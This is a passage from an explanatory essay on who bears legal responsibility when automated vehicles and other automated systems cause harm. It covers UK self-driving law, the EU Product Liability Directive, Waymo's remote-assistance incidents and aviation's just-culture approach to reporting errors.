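The Act requires ministers to make rules that, as far as reasonably practicable, give the user enough time to prepare and take over, but it does not say how many seconds this transition period must last. The car must keep driving safely during that time and cope safely if the user never responds. These rules would address Porter and colleagues' objection to expecting instant takeovers. The government has consulted on the details, including a possible minimum interval, according to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping generally allows at least ten seconds.

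The Act's definition of self-driving leaves the people who most resemble moral crumple zones without immunity. A vehicle does not travel "autonomously" if somebody is monitoring it or its surroundings so as to intervene immediately if needed. Neither Vasquez in Tempe nor George McGee in Key Largo would have qualified for the immunity, because both had to watch the road. Because the immunity protects people who no longer have to supervise, supervisors remain as exposed as before.

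A defendant who qualifies must still show that they were the user-in-charge at the time and, usually, that the transition period had not ended. The proof will probably be in the car's data, which the manufacturer may hold. Defendants need this data at least as much as insurers do, and Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes insurers' access to such data as one of the most significant unresolved issues.

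Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally a company, with general responsibility for keeping it safe and legal. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the car commits a traffic infraction. Ministers may also require the company to nominate a person responsible for the information it gives the government, but that person must consent. The Act makes it an offence for companies to withhold or falsify safety information. But if the company has been honest and the car kills someone through a manoeuvre that would have sent a human driver to prison, there may be nobody to convict.

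Nobody can use the immunity yet, because the government cannot authorise a car until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. In October 2026, techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reported that the Department for Transport still had to analyse responses to its draft statement. The trade association expected a consultation on the rest of the framework around the turn of the year.

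Rules on advertising will arrive sooner. According to the Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026), companies may use "self-driving", "driverless" and similar terms only for authorised or listed vehicles. Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026) gives the starting date as January 7, 2027. "Autopilot" is not on the list, but a separate offence covers marketing that is likely to make people think an unauthorised car can drive itself. This should make it harder for companies to blame drivers for relaxing after encouraging them to do so.

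### Making manufacturers and insurers pay

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product but exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A victim has to prove the damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was negligent.

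Manufacturers can often defend themselves by showing that the defect did not exist when they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect came from a software update under their control, or from their failure to supply an update that the product needed to stay safe.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect, which victims had struggled to do in the early autopilot lawsuits. Once a victim has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply. Courts can also presume a defect or causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, provided the victim shows that it is likely. Elish and Hwang argued in 2015 that liability should reflect how much more designers know than consumers, and these rules go some way towards that.

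In Florida, Tesla does not have to pay the two-thirds of the victims' losses that the jury assigned to McGee. Under the EU rule, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the victims the full amount even though the driver also made a mistake, and could then try to recover part of it from the driver under national law. The operator may still pay in the end, but the victim no longer has a reason to sue the operator first. However, if the operator is the one who was hurt, the court can reduce their compensation for their own carelessness.

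A manufacturer might try to avoid liability by instructing operators to check everything. The court must consider both the instructions and how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. If nobody could check 400 results a day, the instruction to do so should be a weak defence.

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property and data, but not the loss of a loan or benefit through a faulty decision. It usually does not apply to the hospital or employer that deployed the system, unless they substantially modified it. The European Commission proposed a companion directive that would have made it easier to sue over negligence involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025, so claims against deployers depend largely on national law. No court has applied the new rules yet.

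In Britain, a 2018 law requires a car's insurer to compensate people injured while the car was driving itself, and the insurer can then pursue whoever was at fault. Since September 3, 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve have carried passengers in London with a safety driver at the wheel. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), by the law firm Anthony Gold, suggests that the safety driver's presence may prevent the 2018 law from applying. If so, an injured pedestrian would have to prove that somebody was negligent, and the safety driver would be the easiest person to accuse.

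### Removing the supervisor

According to Elish, Google's self-driving car programme, which later became Waymo, decided that it could not reasonably solve the handoff problem. It had let employees try its cars on motorways in 2013. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told Reuters in 2017 that the company had filmed employees napping, putting on makeup and using their phones. Waymo stopped developing features that relied on a driver to take over and concentrated on cars that need no driver.

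A company that removes the human driver can't blame one, so it bears much more of the risk. There is fairly good evidence that this can work. Waymo's researchers and their co-authors compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities and found far fewer injury crashes (Kusano and colleagues, 2025). But the Waymo researchers were assessing their own company's product, and only in places where the company had chosen to operate.

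Waymo's cars still get help from people. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five cars with human drivers also passed it illegally. Nobody was hurt.

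Unlike a safety driver, the remote assistant did not have to watch for hours or take the wheel within seconds, and the car was safely stationary when it sent the question. The question also had a clear answer. If the video was good, the mistake was the assistant's, and some criticism would be fair.

But the assistant controlled very little. Waymo had decided when its cars should ask for help and what they should ask, and its system allowed one wrong answer to send a car past a school bus. The company could have required a second opinion before a car overrode its own decision to stop, which would have added a short delay. The NTSB's preliminary account does not include what the assistant could see or how many other requests they were handling.

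The wider record also suggests that replacing this assistant would not have solved the problem. Austin's school district counted at least 19 violations around its buses, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, and Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update a month before this incident. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the federal road safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause for the Austin incident, so it is too early to call the assistant a moral crumple zone, though someone in that job could easily become one if their wrong answer ever leads to a child's death.

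Remote staff can be useful without being the last safeguard. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, a remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. Britain's Act also offers a better way to assign responsibility for remote work, by allowing ministers to license companies to oversee journeys with no user-in-charge and make them generally responsible for detecting and dealing with problems. Mondaq's *Driverless Trucks And Vans* says this is likely to cover matters such as remote assistance, maintenance and the decision to send a vehicle out. A licensed company could still dismiss an assistant, but the regulator would look to the company first.

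### Separating honest mistakes from recklessness

Investigators can also classify errors by their causes. Elish cites Jerome Lederer, a leader in accident investigation, who objected in 1974 that "pilot error" does not explain why an accident happened. He wanted categories that distinguished errors induced by an aircraft's design from those caused by ignorance, the environment or deliberate bad practice.

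Aviation now has a related principle called just culture. EU law defines it as a culture in which people are not punished for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. A pilot who misreads a confusing display should be able to report the mistake without losing their job, but that protection should not extend to a pilot who flies drunk.

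Honest mistakes are protected because a near miss can reveal a hazard before it kills anyone. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

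Two years later the United States set up a confidential reporting system. NASA runs it, so the reports do not go directly to the regulator that punishes pilots. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can avoid a penalty if the violation did not involve a crime or an accident and other conditions are met.

Protecting people who report problems seems to make them report more. After Denmark introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting by law in 2001, its air traffic control service received 980 reports in a year, up from 15 the year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). The increase shows that controllers had kept many problems to themselves. Accidents are too rare in one small country to measure how many the reports prevented.

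Shielding operators from every penalty could make them less careful, since the threat of blame can deter conduct they know is dangerous. Just culture still penalizes that conduct. It would not have protected Vasquez if she was watching a television show, and the British immunity likewise does not protect a user who ignores a transition demand. Operators also have other reasons to be careful. A pilot who makes a mistake may die in the crash, and most people do not want to hurt anyone.

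Violations are hardest to judge when they have become normal. If most drivers in a fleet glance at their phones and supervisors never object, a manager may call the habit reckless only after somebody dies. That judgment benefits the manager because it keeps the inquiry from going beyond the driver. Someone outside the operator's chain of command should decide whether the conduct was reckless, and should apply the same test to managers who knew about the habit.

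An employer's promise not to punish honest mistakes does not bind a prosecutor, and EU law leaves national criminal law in force. Just culture also does not compensate victims, who need a claim against an insurer, an employer or a manufacturer. A report helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody acted on the engineer's warning at Babcock & Wilcox. But once a company has received a report, it can no longer say that only the operator could have known about the problem.
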